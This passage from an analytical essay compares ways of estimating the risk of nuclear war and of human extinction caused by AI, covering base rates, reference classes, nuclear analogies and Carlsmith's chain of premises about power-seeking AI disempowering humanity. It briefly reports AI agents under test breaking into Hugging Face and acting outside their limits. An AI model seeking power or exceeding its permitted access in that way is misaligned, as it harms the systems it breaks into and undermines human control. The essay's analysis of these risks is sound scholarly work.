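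Nuclear war has far fewer comparable cases to draw on. Hellman suggests looking at war games that got out of hand, and at failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War. But players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 weren't facing nuclear weapons.

Counting near misses doesn't help much on its own in estimating the probability of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, including the Second World War. The other 59 all ended without nuclear war, so the rule of three limits the average chance of escalation to about 5% per incident. With 59 incidents in 72 years, the limit is about 4% a year, which is also what the rule gives for 72 years without nuclear war, with no list of incidents. The number of incidents cancels out because each one added to the list is another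 chance of war but also another occasion on which something stopped it.

Knowing how close each incident came to nuclear war would add information, but historians disagree about that. Baum and colleagues cite Lewis and co-authors, who argued in 2014 that many came quite close, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Even the most famous case is disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. By other accounts, the submarine was never close to firing.

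Hellman thinks about 25% would be a reasonable figure for this incident, since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. That is a very small sample, and people know about the incident because it was so dramatic. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, adds that Soviet procedure required three officers to agree. But Scouras also points out that the incident became public only in 2002 and that there have presumably been other close calls outsiders haven't heard of.

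### Hellman's estimate of the failure rate of deterrence

In 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation in four steps:

1. Something happens that could start such a crisis. Hellman counted three events between 1960 and 2010: American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Three in 50 years is 6% a year.
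2. The event becomes a major crisis. One of the three did, which reduces 6% to 2%.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon. Hellman put the chance at 10% to 50%, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
4. The use of that weapon leads to full-scale war. He again chose 10% to 50%, and the result is 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

That is a risk of between 1.5% and about 33% over the life of a child born at the time. Hellman compared it to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

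Together, the first two steps use only one fact from the historical record, that there was one Cuban crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The number of possible triggers doesn't affect this result. If Hellman had found six instead of three, the rate of triggers would have doubled and the share that became crises would have halved. At the usual 95% level, a single event in 50 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Baum and colleagues also think Hellman should have used ranges for these steps, since slightly different luck could have produced a different count.

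The third step relies on what people in the White House thought at the time. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the White House didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes and gave little thought to the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba. That is a fair reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but using 1% as the low end of the range would have lowered the low end of the final estimate tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

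Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that isn't about Cuba. Including other routes would raise the total. But the last two of the four inputs are guesses, and the result is a lower bound only if none of the inputs is too high.

Hellman later preferred a simpler method, described in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). A risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, since the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years. A risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. If a major crisis like the one in 1962 happens every 66 years, there would be about 15 more in that time, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore estimates the risk at 1% a year, by which he means anything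 from about 0.3% to 3%.

The bottom of that range is easier to defend than the middle. One crisis every 66 years is about a 1.5% chance of a crisis each year, so a 1% annual risk would require two thirds of such crises to end in full-scale war, which is higher than Kennedy's odds. Lesser crises and false alarms could make up the difference, but Hellman doesn't estimate how much they add. A 0.3% annual risk would require only one crisis in five to end that way.

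None of these figures is directly comparable to Laplace's 1.2%, because the 81-year record covers any use of a nuclear weapon in war, while Hellman's final figures cover only full-scale war, which is presumably less likely.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Baum and his co-authors, who work with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, tried to cover every way a nuclear war could start. By nuclear war they mean one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. Their model has 14 scenarios in three groups:

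- Six begin with a deliberate first strike. A direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting escalates, and the escalation is either intended or inadvertent.
- Four begin with a nuclear explosion that isn't an act of war, which a state mistakes for an attack. Someone sets off a state's weapon without authority, a group outside any government builds and detonates its own, or a weapon explodes by accident, at home or abroad.
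- Four begin with a false alarm, caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a research rocket, human error or faulty equipment.

The total rate of nuclear war is then the rate of serious threats times the chance that a threat provokes a first strike, plus the rate of mistaken beliefs in an attack times the chance that such a belief provokes "retaliation".

Baum and colleagues don't fill in the probabilities. They write that doing so would take "considerable guesswork" and that the result would probably be quite mistaken. Their incidents show how often some scenarios begin, but turning them into a probability would require judging how close each one came to catastrophe. The list is also uneven, since it probably includes a larger share of the relevant conventional wars than of incidents involving nuclear terrorism, and more incidents involving the United States than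 other countries. They still think the model is useful because it shows where to intervene. For example, better training reduces false alarms caused by human error but not those caused by faulty equipment.

Hellman's campaign for a proper study eventually led Congress to order one from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The first report from the Academies' committee, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviewed methods and did no risk analysis of its own. The committee thought that Hellman's order-of-magnitude approach "merits further investigation", but noted that nobody had tested it widely and that it wasn't a probabilistic risk assessment of the kind engineers carry out on reactors. It found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and said that expert judgement is often all that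 analysts have. The committee wasn't sure that an overall figure would be much use to policymakers. It concluded that comparing the risk under one policy with the risk under another may be more useful and easier to explain.

This seems right for choosing between policies. It is less helpful to someone deciding how to divide spending between nuclear war and pandemics, because they need at least a rough idea of the total risk from each.

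### When nobody is left to keep the record

The historical record also has a gap that more research can't fill, because nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate catastrophes that destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts.

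Suppose a catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets and leaves observers on only 50 of those 500. Then 550 planets have historians, and 50 of those, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their records. The true frequency is 50%, so a typical historian would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a similar toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the error.

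In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that some events could never appear in our past but denies that this biases estimates based on the record. A sailor who has come through twenty storms has good reason to think the ship is sound, even though he couldn't have concluded anything if it had sunk. Likewise, someone born before 1945 could have calculated that a 10% annual risk of extinction from that year would leave them about one chance in 5,000 of being alive in 2026. Their survival is evidence against such a risk. It's less obvious how this reasoning applies to asteroids, because the impact record covers ages before humans existed.

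The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it might seem. A war with one bomb, or a hundred, would leave billions of people to record it, and RAND's team thought that some people would most likely survive even if every warhead were launched. A lack of witnesses could hide only a war that killed everyone, so it can't explain why nobody has seen a nuclear attack since 1945.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

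People roughly agree on what to count when estimating the risk of nuclear war. With AI they first have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as comparable. Scott Alexander compares two in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which he wrote when GPT-4 was new. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, from *Australopithecus* onwards, and Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. A third possible class is natural extinction. Our species has lasted roughly 300,000 years, and Hellman puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at around 1 in 100 million a year.

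Laplace's rule makes the extremes a little less extreme, but not by much:

| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | about 100 | 0 | 1% per invention |
| Species with a more intelligent successor | about 12 | 12 | 93% per succession |
| Years of human existence | about 300,000 | 0 | 0.0003% per year |

Each class has a weakness. Most inventions, like the plough, couldn't have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is little evidence about one that might. In the species class, some of the earlier species may have gradually evolved into their successors, in which case nothing wiped them out. The result also depends on which species are chosen, since chimpanzees and crows live alongside a more intelligent species and still exist. Natural extinction is the weakest comparison, because a record from before AI can't contain deaths caused by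 AI. That record is useful for estimating the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but the survivorship problem fully applies to it.

One could try to compromise by weighting the classes. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI is like other inventions and a 10% chance that it is like a successor species. Their estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. If they give the species comparison only a 1% chance, the estimate drops to about 2%. Nearly all of the 10% estimate comes from the species comparison, so people who disagree about the final percentage mostly disagree about how closely a superintelligent AI would resemble a new species.

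### Does uncertainty favour safety?

Alexander was replying to Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody could foresee those of fire or the printing press, and that it was still good that people went ahead with the earlier inventions. He considers extinction by AI a "distant possibility", but thinks the same of every other future anyone might describe. Alexander thinks this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy.

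In Alexander's counterexample, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No such ship has ever killed anyone, but nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, including trade, research and missionary work, wouldn't justify putting the chance of an attack at only 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and adding more of them would lower the estimate without making an attack less likely. A lack of proof also doesn't mean the probability is zero. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

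These replies work against the claim that ignorance makes a danger small, but they don't show that the danger is large. Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance also has the fault he finds in the list of a hundred outcomes. He says that people who know nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability, but that figure depends on dividing the possibilities into two. Someone equally ignorant who divides the future into extinction, utopia and muddling through would give each a third. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, and reached his estimate of 33% after thinking about the question at length. The starship story also differs from the AI case because the astronomers have already seen the ship, whereas superintelligence is still a prediction.

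Cowen has a better argument, which doesn't depend on uncertainty. He says that destroying is easier than creating, so a story of destruction is easier to tell than one about how society holds together, and people who keep arguing about the future become steadily more pessimistic. If he's right, that is another reason to give each believable story of doom little weight, but it doesn't determine what the prior should be.

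A sceptic can still say that extinction is so rare that it would take strong evidence to make it likely. Alexander accepts that people should usually begin with base rates, but asks which one. If they start with the rate for inventions, 1%, evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11 would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. If they start with the rate of natural extinction, about 1 in 30,000 per decade, the ratio would have to be more than 3,000. If they start with the rate for displaced species, they would need a ratio of more than 100 in favour of survival to lower the probability to 10%.

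## Judging the comparison with nuclear war

Because people can't agree on a reference class for AI, those who warn about it often fall back on the one man-made catastrophe that nearly everyone takes seriously. They use the comparison with nuclear war to make at least four different arguments:

- Equal priority: preventing nuclear war is a global priority, and human extinction caused by AI would be at least as bad, so preventing it should be a global priority too.
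- Consistency: nobody has a frequency for war between nuclear powers, yet governments rightly work to prevent one, so the lack of a frequency is no reason to ignore AI.
- Precedent: a few people foresaw the atomic bomb when leading physicists thought atomic energy was out of reach, so nobody should dismiss superintelligence just because it doesn't exist yet.
- A direct link: nuclear war is already possible and AI could make it more likely, so anyone who worries about nuclear war has a reason to worry about AI.

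The direct link is a causal claim, while the other three arguments are analogies. Two things can be alike in ways that are irrelevant to how likely either is.

### Which resemblances affect the probability

An analogy supports a probability only if someone can name the shared feature and show that it makes the outcome more likely, not just worse. Plane crashes and falls from cliffs are both usually fatal, but that doesn't make flying as dangerous as walking along a cliff edge. For the same reason, a comparison with nuclear war doesn't support a probability just because both could kill billions. It could support one if rivals in both cases rush because each fears that the other will get ahead, since people who rush make more mistakes. Someone would still have to show that the rivals are rushing.

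Six features of nuclear war plausibly affect how likely it is. AI shares some of them only in part.

| Feature | Nuclear war | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | physicists understand the explosion and have tested it many times | there are workable routes to mass death, but permanent loss of control is still a matter of theory |
| Existing capability | over 12,000 warheads in nine countries | nobody has built a superintelligence |
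| Demonstrated use | two cities in 1945 | none |
| Near misses | dozens of crises, accidents and false alarms | AI agents have acted outside their limits, far short of a catastrophe |
| Actors with a motive | states that threaten to use the weapons but fear retaliation | companies that want to build the systems, a few groups that want mass death, and perhaps the AI itself |
| Defences | deterrence, locks, backup sensors, treaties | developers' safeguards, but no proven way to align a superintelligence |

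The biggest difference is that nuclear warheads already exist, while someone estimating the chance of extinction by AI has to begin with whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and when.

The gap has narrowed a little. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Harford calls an "unsettling" hack, and earlier that year Anthropic had withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because it was so good at hacking, according to the blog post *On AI Doom* (2026). But some near misses come much closer to catastrophe than others. By some accounts, the Soviet submarine in 1962 was one officer's consent away from firing a nuclear torpedo. To kill everyone, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have needed abilities that no AI system is known to have.

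Defences are the one feature on which AI may look worse than nuclear war, but people built most of the defences against nuclear war only after something had gone wrong. The National Academies recount that several American bombers crashed with nuclear weapons on board or dropped them by accident in the 1960s. The United States then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. Engineers also redesigned the weapons to a standard that allows at most a one in a million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the conventional explosive accidentally detonates at one point. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put locks on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. AI developers can learn from small accidents in the same way, but only if those accidents happen before a catastrophe.

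The two columns also describe outcomes of different sizes. A fair comparison would put extinction by AI beside extinction by nuclear war, or nuclear war beside an AI-caused disaster of similar size.

### Equal priority

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known comparison, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Martin Hellman, who had spent years estimating the risk of nuclear war.

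The sentence contains no probability, and "alongside" puts AI on the same list as nuclear war without claiming that the risks are equal. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was meant to open up discussion and publicise how many experts were worried. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further. Its headline describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which a reader could take to mean equally bad, equally likely or both. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also calls for "the same level of effort" against AI risks as the world has made against nuclear war.

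How much effort a danger deserves depends on its probability, the loss if it happens, and how much of the risk the effort would remove. Suppose one catastrophe would kill 800 million people and another eight billion. If a given budget would cut either risk by the same fraction, the larger catastrophe deserves that budget just as much at a tenth of the probability. So Hendrycks can believe that extinction by AI is less likely than nuclear war, but he has to believe that its probability is non-negligible, and comparing death tolls can't show that it is.

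Hendrycks addresses whether effort would work by pointing out that countries have successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risks. But they did so largely by limiting things that inspectors could count. For example, the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles let each side inspect the other's sites. It's much less clear what an inspector would count in a data centre.

Attention is also limited, so a new risk may draw it away from older ones. Harford complains that the AI companies are distracting people from nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics, and he thinks the most dangerous risks are the ones people have stopped watching. Vermeer, who wrote in Scientific American that nuclear war and pandemics seemed more "tangible" to him than AI doom, suggests a partial solution. Fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better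 pandemic surveillance would all make extinction less likely, whether an AI or a human set out to cause it, so nobody has to settle which danger is greater before acting on them.

### Consistency

Gold objects to putting a percentage on extinction from AI partly because nobody has observed such an event and no field has a track record of predicting one. Nobody has observed a nuclear exchange between two states either.

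Governments have nonetheless made major decisions about nuclear weapons, often without estimating any probability. The history compiled by the National Academies includes many examples. In the 1960s analysts found it so hard to assess whether a crisis would escalate that they had people act out invented crises in war games. To assess how easily someone could fire a weapon without permission, they relied on expert judgement and, later, engineering studies of the locks. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Planners compared the capabilities of each side's weapons, but the Academies' committee knows of no assessment of how much the deployments changed the risk of nuclear war. In the 1990s the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons from the former Soviet Union, and few if any public studies examined how this affected the risk of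 war.

A critic who approves of those decisions can't consistently reject work on AI solely because there is no frequency. The critic could instead decide that the nuclear policies had poor foundations too, as some people might after reading that history.

The consistency argument works equally well for every danger that has no record. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *On AI Doom* recalls that people rang the laboratory in tears, begging it not to start the machine. That outcome had no recorded frequency either, but experts weren't seriously worried, because they had physical reasons to rule it out. Since the consistency argument gives the same support to fears of collider black holes and of superintelligent AI, it can't establish whether the chance of either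 catastrophe is 10%, 1%, or one in a billion.

Part of Gold's objection also survives. His own comparison is with Covid, where epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. He is asking for evidence of some kind, not necessarily a frequency, and nuclear analysts can largely provide it. They have the weapons, accident reports and records of several crises. When they had good data about components, they could set a numerical standard such as one in a million. The consistency argument therefore refutes the demand for a frequency, but those who warn about AI still have to produce evidence of other kinds.

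### Szilard and Rutherford

The precedent argument rests mostly on one story. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from transforming atoms were "the merest moonshine". In one version he was speaking only of the means and knowledge then available, and he was right about those. In another he added that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make money from it.

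Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. According to his *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), he was thinking it over on a walk through London when he stopped at a red light on Southampton Row. As the light changed, he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would lead to two, two to four, and four to eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A large enough lump of such an element would keep the reaction going by itself.

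Szilard didn't know which element that was, or whether there was one. He suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that it could break up and release a neutron, but he was wrong because the published mass of helium was inaccurate. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Much of the application relied on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had observed. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but he couldn't interest other physicists. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, but perhaps he would in Russia.

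In December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his request, and in March he and a colleague, Walter Zinn, found in one afternoon that splitting uranium gives off neutrons. Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining chain reaction under a grandstand in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

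Nuclear energy is about as good a precedent as there can be. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. Within days, Leo Szilard, an outsider, worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction, and within twelve years atomic bombs had been used in war. Anyone who argues that superintelligence can't happen because nobody has built it, or because an eminent researcher finds the idea silly, has to explain why the same argument failed for nuclear energy.

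But the physicists who ignored Szilard were not unreasonable. His idea was missing a central step, and his guesses about how to fill it turned out to be wrong. If uranium had released an average of slightly less than one useful neutron per split, he would have been just as clever, but nobody would tell the story. The fact that his forecast came true doesn't prove that it deserved a high probability when he made it.

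*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts a later exchange. In early 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi why he had called Szilard's idea "Nuts!" Fermi answered that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". The page explicitly rejects the moral that every remote possibility is worth worrying about. It objects that Fermi's intuition misled him, and questions where he got the 10%.

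That's a fair question, and Gold asks the same one about Hubinger's 10%. The success of the chain reaction doesn't show that Fermi's figure was wrong, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The page also warns that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. This warning applies to both sides, because people can find equally plausible arguments for things that are false.

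Szilard foresaw a capability. For the catastrophe, the better comparison is H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* Szilard had read in 1932. Writing in 1913, Wells predicted atomic bombs and put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within months of the real date. He also predicted that a world war in 1956 would destroy the world's major cities with those bombs and lead to a world government. Wells was remarkably accurate about the technology but, so far, wrong about what people would do with it. The precedent is therefore a good reason to take seriously the first step of the superintelligence pathway, that companies will build such a system, but it gives much less support to the last step, catastrophe.

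### Warnings that didn't come true

Szilard's story is famous because he turned out to be right. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating machines the size of molecules could escape and consume the living world, an outcome now called grey goo. Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine. Anyone who expected grey goo by now was mistaken, though the warning itself has not exactly failed, since it was about what would happen if someone built one.

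*On AI Doom* goes through several other alarms to see whether people have always feared that new technology would end the world:

- Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might set off fusion in the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found that it wouldn't, and mostly stopped worrying.
- In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A year later they replaced the pause with rules on containment.
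- In the late 1990s people feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Very little went wrong, but only after organisations had spent an estimated 300 to 600 billion dollars on repairs.
- The collider's black holes frightened the public but not the experts.

The post concludes that only nuclear weapons have caused a lasting fear of extinction shared by experts, as AI does now. It argues that this comparison is far from reassuring, because decades of diplomacy prevented nuclear war.

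This is a fair-minded review, but it chooses cases inconsistently. It sets recombinant DNA aside partly because nobody serious expected extinction. Earlier, it uses Covid as its main example of a warning that people ignored with disastrous results. Experts had said for decades that the world was unprepared for a pandemic, and in 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. But Covid wasn't an extinction threat either, so if recombinant DNA is excluded for that reason, Covid should be too.

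With so few cases, the percentage depends heavily on which ones we count. Of eight warnings, Szilard's chain reaction and the pandemic came true, while Wells's atomic war, the burning atmosphere, recombinant DNA, the year 2000, the collider and grey goo have not, which gives 25%. Leaving out recombinant DNA and the year 2000, because precautions may have prevented the harm, gives two out of six, or 33%. Counting only ideas that a leading scientist dismissed and that later proved right gives 100% by definition. Counting only experts' warnings of extinction leaves nuclear weapons, which gives zero out of one so far. None of these percentages is a base rate for warnings about AI.

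Precautions make warnings hard to judge, because a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards. The usual reply, that the precautions must have worked, is too convenient to accept without evidence. For the year 2000 computer bug, a researcher could compare organisations that spent heavily on repairs with similar ones that didn't, but nobody can compare our world with one that made no effort to prevent nuclear war.

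To get a fair sample, researchers would need to fix a rule for choosing warnings before looking at the outcomes. The rule might cover every warning in certain journals and newspapers between 1900 and 2000 that a new technology would kill more than a million people. They would have to include warnings that have since been forgotten, and record what each one predicted and by when, whether anyone built the technology, what precautions people took and what happened. They'd also need to decide how to treat warnings with no deadline. This would be a lot of work, and some of the decisions would still be debatable.

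Even a fair sample of past warnings would contain no true warnings of extinction, since nobody would be left to record one. It would also give only a prior, which would still need adjusting for how warnings about AI differ from the rest. *On AI Doom* suggests that one difference is how many experts in the field share the fear. That would justify a higher estimate if experts have usually been less worried about false alarms than about real ones. The atmosphere and collider scares fit that pattern, but the case of Szilard's physicists doesn't.

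### Could AI cause a nuclear war?

If AI could start a nuclear war, it wouldn't matter how closely the two dangers resemble each other. It might do so by worsening a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1958, when he argued that the United States could make itself less safe by making Soviet weapons vulnerable. As the National Academies explain his reasoning, two governments that both want to avoid a war can still start one if each fears a first strike by the other and would rather strike first than second. An AI system that helped one side find the other's submarines or mobile missiles would give both sides more reason to strike early. It might do so even if it didn't work very well, as long as the other side believed it did.

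AI could also cause or worsen a false alarm. In January 2018 people in Hawaii received a false warning of a North Korean missile. The American government didn't overreact, because other sensors showed no attack, the officers responsible admitted their mistake at once, and nobody in Washington expected North Korea to attack Hawaii. The Academies ask readers to imagine the same mistake in North Korea. The warning system there depends on radars and has fewer backups, and an officer who confessed to an error might face worse than dismissal. An American attack could also have seemed quite likely after President Trump's recent statements. A hacked radar or a convincing fake message would be more dangerous there than in Hawaii.

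This pathway is shorter than the one to extinction by superintelligence. The warheads exist, the governments have plans for using them, and the AI needn't be smarter than people or have any goals of its own. An estimate also has a starting point, because AI's contribution is only a difference:

added risk = P(nuclear war with AI) − P(nuclear war without AI)

If the annual risk of nuclear war without AI were 1% and AI increased it by a tenth, AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year. AI could also lower the risk, since software that quickly recognised a faulty sensor might prevent a war. An estimate therefore needs evidence about whether AI would raise or lower the risk on balance, and by how much.

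The direct link can justify keeping AI away from launch decisions and warning systems, or at least testing it very thoroughly first, without any figure for superintelligence. It gives little support to a claim about human extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

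## Combining the steps of a pathway

Base rates put the chance of extinction by AI close to zero or close to certainty, depending on the reference class, and the comparison with nuclear war doesn't settle the question. Another method is to estimate each step of a pathway separately and then combine the estimates. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are about the estimates.

### The chain rule

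To find the probability that several steps all happen, take the probability of the first, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For three steps:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

This is the chain rule, and it holds for any events. The word "given" matters because one event can make another more likely. Suppose a family forgets to lock the back door on 10% of nights and forgets to set the burglar alarm on 20%. People who are tired enough to forget the door are probably tired enough to forget the alarm. If they forget the alarm on 60% of the nights when they forget the door, the chance that they forget both is 6%, not the 2% we would get by multiplying 10% by 20%.

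### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith applied the chain rule to a pathway in which humanity loses control of AI by 2070. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

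| Premise | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
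| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two credences of 40% reduce the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thinks training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a lot. His other 40% is the chance that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, escalates to the end of human power. He thinks people might respond effectively after damage on that scale, but he is far from certain that they would.

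Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent loss of control might not meet that definition, so the last premise is a separate step. Carlsmith's 5% doubt about that premise allows for the possibility that the systems that took over would make something good of the future.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the rest unchanged would give 9.9%. Raising the premises at 65% to 74%, the one at 80% to 91%, and those at 40% to 46% would give 10%. The first change would suggest that he had learned something about technology, and the second that he had become slightly more pessimistic about almost every premise.

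Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also calls the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. As with Hellman's lower bound for nuclear war, the result is sure to be a lower bound only if none of the inputs is too high.

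### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps usually get a number that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. By Yudkowsky's account, Silver listed six things Trump had to do and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to about 1.6%.

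By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had completed the first four steps. On Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of completing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. He went on to win the nomination.

One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the difference between 25% and 74% is harder to explain, because Silver's figures for the last two stages should already have assumed that Trump would get through the first four. His success in the first four should not have changed those figures much.

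Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people fail to condition on the earlier steps. A candidate who has won months of primaries is probably more popular than people thought in August, and the forecaster has to imagine that candidate when estimating the later stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Correcting only the last two stages would have raised Silver's estimate to just 4.6%. But if each success had also improved Trump's chances at the next stage, making the six figures 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 80%, the estimate would have been 12%.

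People also avoid extreme probabilities. The last two stages would need figures like 90% and 80% to have a combined chance of about 74%, and those would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step can't give an event with 20 steps more than about a 12% chance. Yet most people get to work, even though an ordinary journey there has at least 20 steps that all have to go right.

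The other error is to ignore alternative routes. If an event can happen without one of the listed steps, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the probability of only one route to it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much in Silver's case, but says he has often seen it elsewhere.

His harshest criticism was for Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities *were* conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of how well the method works before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages at all or making one of these mistakes while doing so. Another participant recalled that the top forecasters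 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

Kaufman and the commenters are right that the chain rule can't be a fallacy. If the conditional probabilities are correct, so is their product. Avoiding the multiplication doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Carlsmith points out, compressing an argument into one or two premises may hide how many things have to be true. The errors Yudkowsky describes are still common enough to be worth checking for, but anyone who accuses a particular estimate of the fallacy should be able to say which number is wrong.

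One check is to divide the same pathway differently. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If a reluctance to use high numbers had kept his first estimate low, halving the number of premises should have raised the result. This is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to the longer version and was trying to be consistent.

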